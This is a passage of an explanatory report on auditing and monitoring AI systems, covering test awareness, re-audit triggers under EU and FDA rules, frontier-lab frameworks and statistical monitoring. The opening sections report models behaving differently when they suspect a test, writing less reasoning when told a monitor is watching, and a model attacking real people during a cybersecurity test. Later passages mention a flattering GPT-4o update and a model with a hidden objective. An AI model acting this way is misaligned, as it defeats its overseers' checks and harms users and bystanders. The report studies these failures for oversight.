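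Repeating the test every month would give the auditor 12,000 cases a year and a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate would still be 0.4%, because more tests reduce only random error and this error isn't random. Unannounced dates would not help either, because the model reacts to the content of the conversation, not the date. The true effect of suspicion is probably much smaller than in this example, but the auditor could not measure it by repeating the same test.

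Auditors can measure the effect by running the same task with and without signs of an evaluation, as peralice did, and reporting both results. They can also compare test results with decisions from real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors actively look for failures.

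Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching (凤凰网科技). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore poor evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

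A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse a bad result, however. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can harm them.

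## Which changes should trigger a new audit?

The exceptions in the eye-examination schedule, for new diagnoses, symptoms and pregnancy, each have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Event in eye care | What the physician does | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | examines the patient at once | someone discovers that a system is already doing higher-risk work |
| New symptoms or an injury | examines the patient promptly | a serious incident or a run of complaints |
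| Planned pregnancy in a woman with diabetes | examines her before conception and again early in the pregnancy | the provider plans a new model, tool or use |
| Diabetes that develops only during pregnancy | adds no examination | a change that experience shows to be harmless |

Like type 2 diabetes, a risky use of an AI system can go unnoticed for a long time. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare job candidates. Nobody has updated the assistant, but it now influences who gets hired. An auditor called in at that point should review past decisions as well as test the current system.

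Pregnancy is the most useful comparison for updates, because the patient can tell her physician about it before her risk rises. A provider also knows about most of its updates in advance, so an auditor can examine the new version before its release and again soon afterwards. The hard part is deciding which updates should get these examinations.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A change made after the system goes on sale or into use qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

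1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or it alters the purpose for which the system passed its assessment.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that makes a system count as a new one. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, though, nobody has to repeat tests of aspects the change doesn't affect. A customer who makes such a change legally becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment.

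Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the initial assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to be substantial. Four milder changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
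- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes significantly.

Any of the four changes could affect who gets an interview. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes should trigger a new audit.

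The Act makes an exception for planned changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment, because a broader one allows more updates later without reassessment.

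When providers assess their own systems, as they do for most uses in Annex III, they also write their own lists of exempt changes, and no outsider has to approve the list before the system goes on sale.

The Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, sets a separate trigger for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company with an old hiring tool therefore has a reason to leave its design alone, or to describe a redesign as minor. It might also postpone an improvement that would make the tool fairer.

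### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific changes in advance. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA's current guidance on using them for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

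Suppose a company sells a program that reads retinal photographs and recommends which people with diabetes should see a specialist. The company expects to retrain the program as it collects more photographs. It submits a plan with the device, containing the three parts that the FDA summarised in the Federal Register (2024):

1. **The planned changes.** The company lists each one specifically enough for someone to check it later, for example "retrain the model on new photographs from the same types of camera". It also states whether every clinic will get the same version.
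2. **The method.** For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to clinics. It sets pass marks in advance. The new version might have to find at least 90% of patients who need a specialist, in every age group.
3. **The impact assessment.** The company compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes would affect one another and what they would do together.

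The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the method and the new version passes. A version that finds only 87% of cases among patients over 70 fails, so the company can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover changes that aren't on the list, however well the new version performs. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review.

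When the FDA first discussed this approach in 2019, it gave the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker could plan to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the improved software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review before advertising that ability, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

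By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices. The list did not show which of them had a change control plan, so readers could not tell from it how many makers used the policy.

The plan resembles the EU's exemption for foreseen changes, but the FDA examines the list of changes and the pass marks before anyone relies on them. That is a strong reason to prefer the American version for AI systems whose providers would otherwise assess themselves. But a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. A company that retrains one model on one kind of photograph usually knows this, while the provider of a general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder to describe next year's abilities and set a pass mark for each.

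### One system through a year of changes

Suppose the retinal program is on sale in both the EU and the United States in 2029, when the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices. It runs on the company's own copy of a model that can read images and follow written instructions. The company had the program assessed in January, and its change control plan covers only retraining.

The last column of the table applies the update formula, with the same invented probabilities for each type of update and the same 2.4% ceiling. It assumes that no other rule has prompted an audit in the meantime.

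| Change | EU AI Act | FDA | Update formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, new prompt: shorter explanations | no new assessment, unless the change affects compliance | no new submission, unless the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | risk of 0.1%, no audit |
| May, new tool: the program sets the date of each patient's next photograph | probably substantial, because it has a new function with new risks | new submission, because the change is outside the plan | risk of 1.1%, no audit |
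| August, new weights: retraining on newer photographs | not substantial if the initial assessment covered it | no new submission if the new version passes the plan's tests | risk of 3.1%, audit due |
| November, new user group: pregnant women with diabetes | probably substantial, because the purpose has changed | new submission, because the plan doesn't cover this group | no update, so no audit |

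The legal tests and the update formula give different results for three of the four changes. The formula doesn't account for the pregnant women at all, because the company hasn't altered the software. But their disease can advance faster, so a schedule that the program learned from other patients may leave them waiting too long. The legal tests would require an assessor in May and November but would allow the retrained model based on the company's own results.

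February's prompt change looks like the easy case, but the company can't be sure without testing it. A rule that exempted all prompt edits would have missed the harm from Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code.

The table also omits changes in the people around the system. If clinics stop asking a nurse to check doubtful photographs, mistakes that the nurse used to catch will reach patients, and an auditor who tracks only software versions would not notice the change. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect compliance includes new arrangements for human oversight, along with changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards.

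### Triggers at AI companies

The largest AI developers have their own triggers, mostly for catastrophic risks. Some depend on computing power, as in Google DeepMind's original framework. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use computing power. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

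The computing power used in training is a poor guide to many of the changes that matter, although it is easy to measure and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A new tool or system prompt requires no training, and someone can use a tiny fraction of the original computing power to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI has also said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

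OpenAI decides when to test a model mainly by its measured ability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests of every frontier model the company plans to release, and of any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It also requires tests when a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A small update requires tests if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

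The rule for small updates is partly circular, since somebody has to test an update to learn that its abilities have grown unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers only a partial solution, because the lighter tests it describes are optional. The company may run them when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. OpenAI promises a full risk assessment and an updated report if the grounds for accepting a model's risk no longer hold, which could happen because of further training, riskier connections to other software or a serious incident.

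Both an ability trigger and an incident trigger occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model at that level, which requires stronger safeguards.

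Some triggers depend on the stage a model has reached, such as the reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* before staff use a model and before its release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A stage is harder to dispute than an ability score, because everyone can agree on whether staff have started using a model. But a model on sale has already passed the last stage, so later updates need another trigger.

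These rules would do little for the retinal program. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The April 2025 version moved persuasion risks to other company policies. Nine days later, OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Flattery was outside all three categories, so even if OpenAI had applied the framework perfectly, it would not have had to audit the update for flattery.

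### Small changes that add up

Suppose an auditor tests the retinal program and finds that it identifies 92% of patients who need a specialist. The rules require a new audit if an update lowers that figure by more than one percentage point. The company then releases eight updates, each lowering it by half a point. No single update triggers a new audit, but the program now identifies only 88% of these patients.

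Comparing each version with the last audited one solves this problem. The third update leaves the program 1.5 points below the audited version, so an audit is due. OpenAI makes a similar comparison every six months when it decides whether its most capable models need new reports. It can leave a report unchanged if, for example, the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment if a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

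A fixed comparison also makes gradual decline easier to measure. A test on 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a half-point drop could easily be chance, but the four-point drop after eight updates is much harder to miss. Testing both versions on the same photographs reduces the noise. To do this, the company has to keep the audited version, or at least its answers. The comparison should cover each group of patients, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another.

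Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' work. The paper also recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules, so that fear of a new assessment doesn't discourage improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the project's supporters or contributors, and all three would benefit from that recommendation. The recommendation may still be right, but it makes the periodic check more important.

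A maximum number of updates, such as the four allowed in the earlier example, is simpler. Nobody would need to measure the effect of each update, so the limit also covers faults that the tests don't look for. However, a provider could combine ten edits into one release so that they count as one update. A limit on the size of each change would instead encourage providers to split a large change into pieces. Regulators can discourage both by counting individual changes and measuring the total difference from the audited version.

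#### When the change is in another system

Comparing a system with its audited version does not detect changes made outside it, such as in another system whose output it uses. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to advise on the anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it sounds an alarm after the operation. The fourth helps allocate beds.

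The maker of the risk estimator then recalibrates it, as its change plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A "high-risk" score now refers to a somewhat different group of people. The maker of the alarm system tested it with the old scores, so it may now miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it. It is possible that none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification.

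The hospital therefore needs its own trigger, which should require a test of the whole chain whenever one system's output changes. It also has to hear about the change. The Act requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. They could use that agreement to require notice of updates, but the risk estimator's maker may have no contract with the maker of the alarm system. The hospital deals with both, so it is in the best position to tell each about the other's updates.

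### Who decides whether a change counts?

Under most of these rules, the provider first decides whether its own change is big enough to require a new assessment. It has a reason to say no, since an assessment costs money and may delay a release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a doubtful case. Other executives can reject its recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to models. That is some evidence of independence, but the committee can act only on changes it hears about.

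A regulator could require providers to record every change, give a reason whenever they don't seek an audit, and have outsiders check a random sample of the records. Suppose a provider makes 200 changes in a year and wrongly classifies 20 as minor. An auditor who examines 20 of the 200 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the penalty for a false entry is large, the provider has good reason to classify changes honestly.

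The sample can't include a change that the provider left out of the record. But an auditor could use the monitoring methods of Chauvin and colleagues to look for such changes from outside, then ask the provider about any suspected change whose date doesn't match the record. Unexplained gaps in required records are already a serious matter for a drug company or a bank.

### Why not audit every change?

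A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous update would also catch many harmless ones. Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for even a rapid review, so if every update triggered one, a provider with weekly updates would generate at least six years of review work every year.

Eye-screening programmes photograph everyone's eyes and send only people with signs of serious disease to a specialist. AI providers could likewise run automated tests on every update and call an auditor only when the results look worrying.

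Suppose that five of 1,000 updates contain serious faults. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Rule | Audits | Serious faults found | Audits per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every update | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Audit all updates in broad categories | 400 | 5 | 80 |
| Audit only major new versions | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| Test every update automatically, then audit those that fail | 54 | 4 | 14 |

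For the last rule, the automated tests are assumed to catch four of the five faulty updates and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. This rule requires only slightly more audits than the rule for major versions and finds one more fault. But automated tests miss problems that the people who write them overlook. A rule that relied on OpenAI's tests alone would not have triggered an audit of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

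Some changes should therefore trigger an audit whatever the automated tests show. New powers to act, new kinds of user and new purposes are good candidates, because the existing tests may not cover the situations they create. The retinal program would need an audit in May, when it starts setting appointment dates, and another before it is first used on a pregnant patient. A retrained model that stays close to the audited version could be deployed on its test results alone, and the shorter explanations would need only an automated check that the program still refers the same patients.

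## Can continuous monitoring replace scheduled audits?

Continuous monitoring can replace the part of an audit that counts frequent, recognisable failures, and it can detect an increase in them within days instead of months. People still have to look for rare and unexpected faults, and to examine the monitoring itself and the organisation that runs the system.

A change-triggered audit depends on somebody knowing about the change. Monitoring software measures a system's behaviour every day or every week, so it can also pick up unrecorded updates, server faults and drift. But when APRA, the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a group of large firms used AI, it reported that few had monitoring that could catch drift, bias or failed controls in time. APRA's letter, quoted in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026), also called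 audits at a single point in time "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time".

### The European specification

ETSI, one of three official European standards organisations, published a procedure for continuous audits in January 2026. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The provider collects the laws, standards and company policies that apply to the system. If two of them conflict, the law comes first.
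2. **Metrics.** The provider turns each requirement into something software can measure, and sets a threshold and a schedule. It has to justify the threshold.
3. **Evidence.** Software collects material such as logs and sample answers, and calculates the metrics.
4. **Comparison.** The software compares each result with its threshold.
5. **Status report.** The software reports whether the system conforms, with links to the evidence.
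6. **Follow-up.** The provider corrects any failure, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

Before the automated steps begin, people with a stake in the system, such as regulators or customers, review and approve the method from step 2. They repeat this approval only after a significant change to the system, its data or its requirements. ETSI doesn't define "significant", so the provider faces unclear cases like those under the EU AI Act. Steps 3 to 6 run far more often, starting on a set schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after events such as a security problem.

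The provider can use the results to assess itself or pass them to an outside auditor. A certification body could also connect its own software to the evidence and maintain a "living certificate", renewing or revoking it as new data arrived. By contrast, a certificate under the AI Act can last four or five years. The Act requires monitoring after sale but doesn't prescribe ETSI's method.

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped develop continuous auditing, advocates it in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, arguing that audits every six to twelve months leave long periods in which nobody would notice a new problem. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, by two of the institute's researchers (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026), proposes extending the method to general-purpose models.

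#### An assistant that leaks personal data

One of ETSI's two worked examples involves an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customers' requests for help and drafts replies. The assistant might copy a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log, where the wrong person could read it.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Scoping | EU data protection law and the AI Act lead to one requirement: no readable personal data in answers or logs |
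| Metrics | the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, which may be at most 0.5% |
| Schedule | every week, and whenever the company deploys a new model |
| Evidence | one program looks for names and another for patterns such as phone numbers, and the company keeps the results for 180 days |
| Comparison | 0.3% in July 2025, below the threshold |
| Status | conformant |

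The requirement forbids any readable personal data, but the metric allows it in one in 200 outputs. An assistant that writes 10,000 summaries a day could therefore leak personal data in 50 of them and still pass. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms.

The 0.3% also includes only the leaks the scanner detected. If the scanner misses half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is above the threshold. An auditor would have to plant known examples of personal data to find out how many the scanner misses.

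Averaging can also hide a short fault. ETSI's sample report covers a month. If the assistant leaked data in 5% of its outputs on one day and 0.3% on all the others, it would still pass, with a monthly average of about 0.45%. The average for the week that included the bad day would be almost 1%, which would clearly fail.

In ETSI's other example, a program that forecasts demand for a shop's products compares recent sales data with its training data. The index of difference reaches 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20, so the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the provider has about a week to retrain the model.

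#### A test on medical images

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images. The system's training data came from ROCO, a collection of captioned radiology images. To illustrate how the method can assess conformity with industry guidelines, the researchers applied part of a questionnaire that German notified bodies use for AI in medical devices.

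The test supports the claim that some written requirements can be turned into automated checks, but it is not evidence that those checks would find faults in a working hospital, or find them sooner than an auditor would. To test that, the researchers would need to run the monitoring alongside ordinary audits and compare what each found.

### A statistical alarm

If a simple threshold is close to the normal failure rate, chance alone will often set it off, but if it is far above that rate, a moderate increase can go unnoticed for a long time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids much of this problem by adding up evidence from one day to the next. Ewan Page introduced it in 1954, and engineers have long used similar methods to monitor factories.

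Suppose the bank's mortgage assistant normally gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the bank wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. A grader, which may be a person or a program, checks 1,000 answers a day. Each answer adds or subtracts a little evidence, depending on how much likelier it would be at the higher rate:

- A bad answer is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693.
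- A good answer is slightly less likely at 2%, so it subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or 0.0102.

The bank adds each day's evidence to a running total but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's evidence)

At the normal rate, there are about 10 bad answers a day, and the daily evidence averages −3.1. At 2%, there are about 20, and the daily evidence averages +3.9. The bank raises an alarm when the total passes 7. In this invented example, the failure rate doubles at the start of day 5.

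| Day | Bad answers | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | +4.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 19 | +3.2 | 7.8, alarm |

Day 3 was slightly worse than usual by chance, and the total soon returned to zero. The floor at zero prevents a long good period from offsetting later bad days. Without it, 100 normal days would lower the total to about −310, and it would take about 80 bad days to bring it back to zero.

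Monitoring would detect the problem in about two days on average, compared with six months for a yearly audit. The two-day delay is roughly the threshold divided by the daily evidence, or 7/3.9. At the assistant's 10,000 conversations a day, monitoring would reduce the extra bad answers before detection from about 18,000 to about 200. With a threshold of 7 and one update a day, false alarms would be at least e⁷, or about 1,100, days apart on average.

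Preventing false alarms delays detection only slightly. Suppose the bank monitors 100 metrics, each with its own running total. At a threshold of 7, it could get a false alarm every 11 days or so. Raising the threshold to 11.6 would again space false alarms at least 1,100 days apart, and the average delay would rise only to about three days.

*Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (2025) recounts proofs by Lorden and Moustakides that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. But *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) points out that this guarantee requires knowing exactly how the data are distributed before and after the change. An alarm designed for a rise to 2% reacts slowly if the rate rises only to 1.3%, because the total still falls on an average day. One remedy is to run several totals at once, each designed for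 a different size of change.

The two-day delay also depends on having 1,000 graded answers a day. With 100 a day, the delay would be about 18 days, and with 10 it would be about six months, which is no better than a yearly audit.

### What has monitoring caught in medicine?

Hospitals are a good place to look for evidence because medical AI has clear dangers and researchers have spent years studying how to monitor it. So far, monitoring has worked better for detecting measurable changes than for judging open-ended text.

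*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested CUSUM on a program that looks for breast cancer. The researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 cases and tracked the program's sensitivity, the share of cancers it found. CUSUM quickly detected a lasting drop in sensitivity and raised few false alarms. However, the researchers simulated the drop, and they already knew which patients had cancer. A clinic may not learn that the program missed a cancer until months later, when the patient develops symptoms.

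If correct answers arrive three months late, the alarm will come three months and two days after the fault begins. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists scarce correct answers among the main obstacles to monitoring medical AI, along with manual checks and coarse averages. It argues for replacing informal checks with formal statistical tests.

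One way to avoid the delay is to monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting decline, describes a study that applied CUSUM to two collections of audio recordings for detecting COVID-19. The alarm was based on how much new recordings differed from earlier ones, so nobody had to know which patients were ill.

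An input alarm can't show whether the system's answers have become worse. It may go off only because a clinic has bought better microphones and new recordings sound different. Missing a real problem is more dangerous than a false alarm. If mortgage law changes, the bank's customers may ask the same questions as before, so the inputs look normal while the assistant's answers are out of date.

#### Faults that affect only some people

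*KAISEN* (2026) describes a tool that applies CUSUM to gaps between groups of patients, because a system can become less fair while its overall performance looks stable. Its developers call this part of the work "an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical monitoring tool".

Suppose 50 of the mortgage assistant's 1,000 graded answers each day are in Spanish, and the failure rate for those rises from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 1.45%, and the overall total hardly grows on an average day. A separate total for Spanish answers would raise the alarm in two or three days. But the bank would need to have decided beforehand to separate the languages, and for groups it doesn't normally record, it would also need to find out which customers belong to them.

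### Can an AI system grade the answers?

The mortgage example assumed a grader was available, but checking 1,000 answers a day is a lot of work for people, so many providers use another AI model. In medicine, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. The article also reviews the evidence on AI graders, much of it from recent preprints.

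AI graders are much better at noticing errors in a text than omissions. In one study, researchers removed a fact from a medical note and asked AI graders to tell the two versions apart. Across eight designs, the graders did little better than chance, although they detected added or altered facts well. A grader may well pass a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns. Performance partly recovered when the grader checked each fact in the conversation against the note.

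High agreement with doctors can also be misleading. Suppose doctors consider five of 100 notes unsafe. A grader that passes all 100 agrees with the doctors 95% of the time but finds none of the unsafe notes. In a study of a system that advises on children's care, AI graders agreed with doctors when rating safety on a scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

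Even moderate grading errors slow the statistical alarm. Suppose the mortgage assistant's grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. When the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged answers rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. An alarm designed for that change would need about two weeks to detect it instead of two days.

#### When the grader changes

The grader is also an AI system that someone can update. In an audit of three commercial programs that write medical notes, researchers changed only the grader's instructions, and the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A monitoring chart would have shown a sudden, steep drop in quality, although the notes were the same. A change that made the grader confirm fewer errors could hide a real decline.

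The supplier of the grader's model may also update it without changing the model's name. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of cases that doctors have already marked and periodically running the grader on them again. If its marks on these cases change, the grader has changed. Doctors should also review a random sample of new cases, including ones the grader passed, because the old cases can't show whether it works for new kinds of patient.

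The researchers also propose using CUSUM to track how often doctors disagree with the grader. A rising total would not show whether the grader, the medical system or the patients had changed, so somebody would have to investigate.

Doctors are not a perfect standard either. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's work on 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement about which of its warnings mattered, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers asked. Many studies do less checking than this. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three.

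### What do the metrics leave out?

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and reviews 87 papers. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but many did not know what to measure. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

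Companies tend to measure what is easy to measure. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The bank can easily count how often its assistant reveals a phone number, but it is much harder to measure how often the assistant persuades someone to take a loan they can't afford, and the customer may not realize for years that they can't afford it.

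People may also improve a monitored number without improving the system. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 percentage points when graded by one AI model, and by 13.1 points when graded by a model from another family. The prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, which a company monitoring only overconfidence would have missed.

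#### Rare and severe failures

CUSUM detects a change by counting failures, so it is slow when failures are rare. Suppose the mortgage assistant makes a ruinous mistake in one answer out of 100,000, and the rate doubles. If the bank grades 1,000 answers a day, it would then see about one such mistake every 50 days, and CUSUM would take about five years to raise an alarm.

As with updates, establishing a low failure rate takes a long clean record. A hospital needs 299 severe cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes this problem with AI for medical images. The method could support a 5% limit on severe errors in two of three settings, but it could not support a 1% limit in any of them. After a correction for making several claims at once, even a perfect record would not have been enough, because the data contained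 too few severe cases.

Auditors can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur, though this doesn't let them measure the failure rate any faster. They can write difficult test cases, attack the system's safeguards or look for weaknesses in its design. A tester who discovers a reliable way to make the assistant reveal a customer's account has found a serious fault, even if no customer has yet triggered it. These tests are less reliable when a model can detect them and behave differently, so testers also need records of real use.

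#### Who supplies the evidence?

Under ETSI's procedure, the provider defines the scope, writes the metrics, runs the measurements and produces the evidence. An outside auditor is supposed to check or formally accept the scope and metrics, and then judges the results the provider makes available. A provider that leaves out a log that shows problems could keep its certificate while the system fails.

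Some NIST participants doubted whether companies should be trusted to monitor their own compliance. Rao and colleagues also describe obstacles that even an honest company could face. Different suppliers may keep different parts of the logs, privacy rules may limit what an auditor can read, and employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor.

Outsiders can reduce this dependence by collecting some evidence themselves. An auditor could combine surprise checks of the raw logs with hourly probes like those of Chauvin and colleagues, which need no help from the provider.

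### Which audit tasks still need people?

Brown, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, argues that monitoring itself needs an audit, in which somebody independent checks whether the metrics match the requirements, whether the thresholds make sense and whether the grader works. Brown has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but ETSI's procedure supports it by requiring approval of the method before the automated steps begin. Gomez and colleagues worry about tools endlessly checking other tools, and here too a person has to examine one of the tools at some point.

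Internal auditors already use continuous auditing for ordinary business records. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) describes a move from occasional checks of small samples to ongoing checks of larger ones. Continuous auditing suits payments well because software can compare each invoice with the amount the company paid. Some AI tasks also have a record to check results against, but many do not.

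| Audit task | What monitoring can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Count common failures | detect an increase within days | choose the metrics and check the grader |
| Notice drift | detect unusual inputs | decide whether the answers have become worse |
| Notice unannounced updates | detect a change in the model's output | find out what changed and whether it matters |
| Find rare, severe failures | record those that occur | attack the system and test difficult cases |
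| Find new kinds of fault | flag some unusual behaviour | read conversations and investigate complaints |
| Examine the organisation | track deadlines and missing records | interview staff and test whether someone can stop a release |

Some of this work requires more access than an ordinary customer has. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The METR evaluator who found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring also needed to work inside the company. The monitoring could not have revealed that gap because it never received the unlabelled activity.

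A provider can estimate how much monitoring would shorten the time that serious faults go undetected. Suppose its metrics cover 70% of these faults and detect them in two days on average, while a yearly audit finds the other 30% after an average of six months. The average time to detection falls from about 182 days with the audit alone to about 56 with both. Almost all of the remaining delay comes from faults the metrics don't cover, so faster alerts would barely help, but a second audit each year would cut the average to about 29 days.
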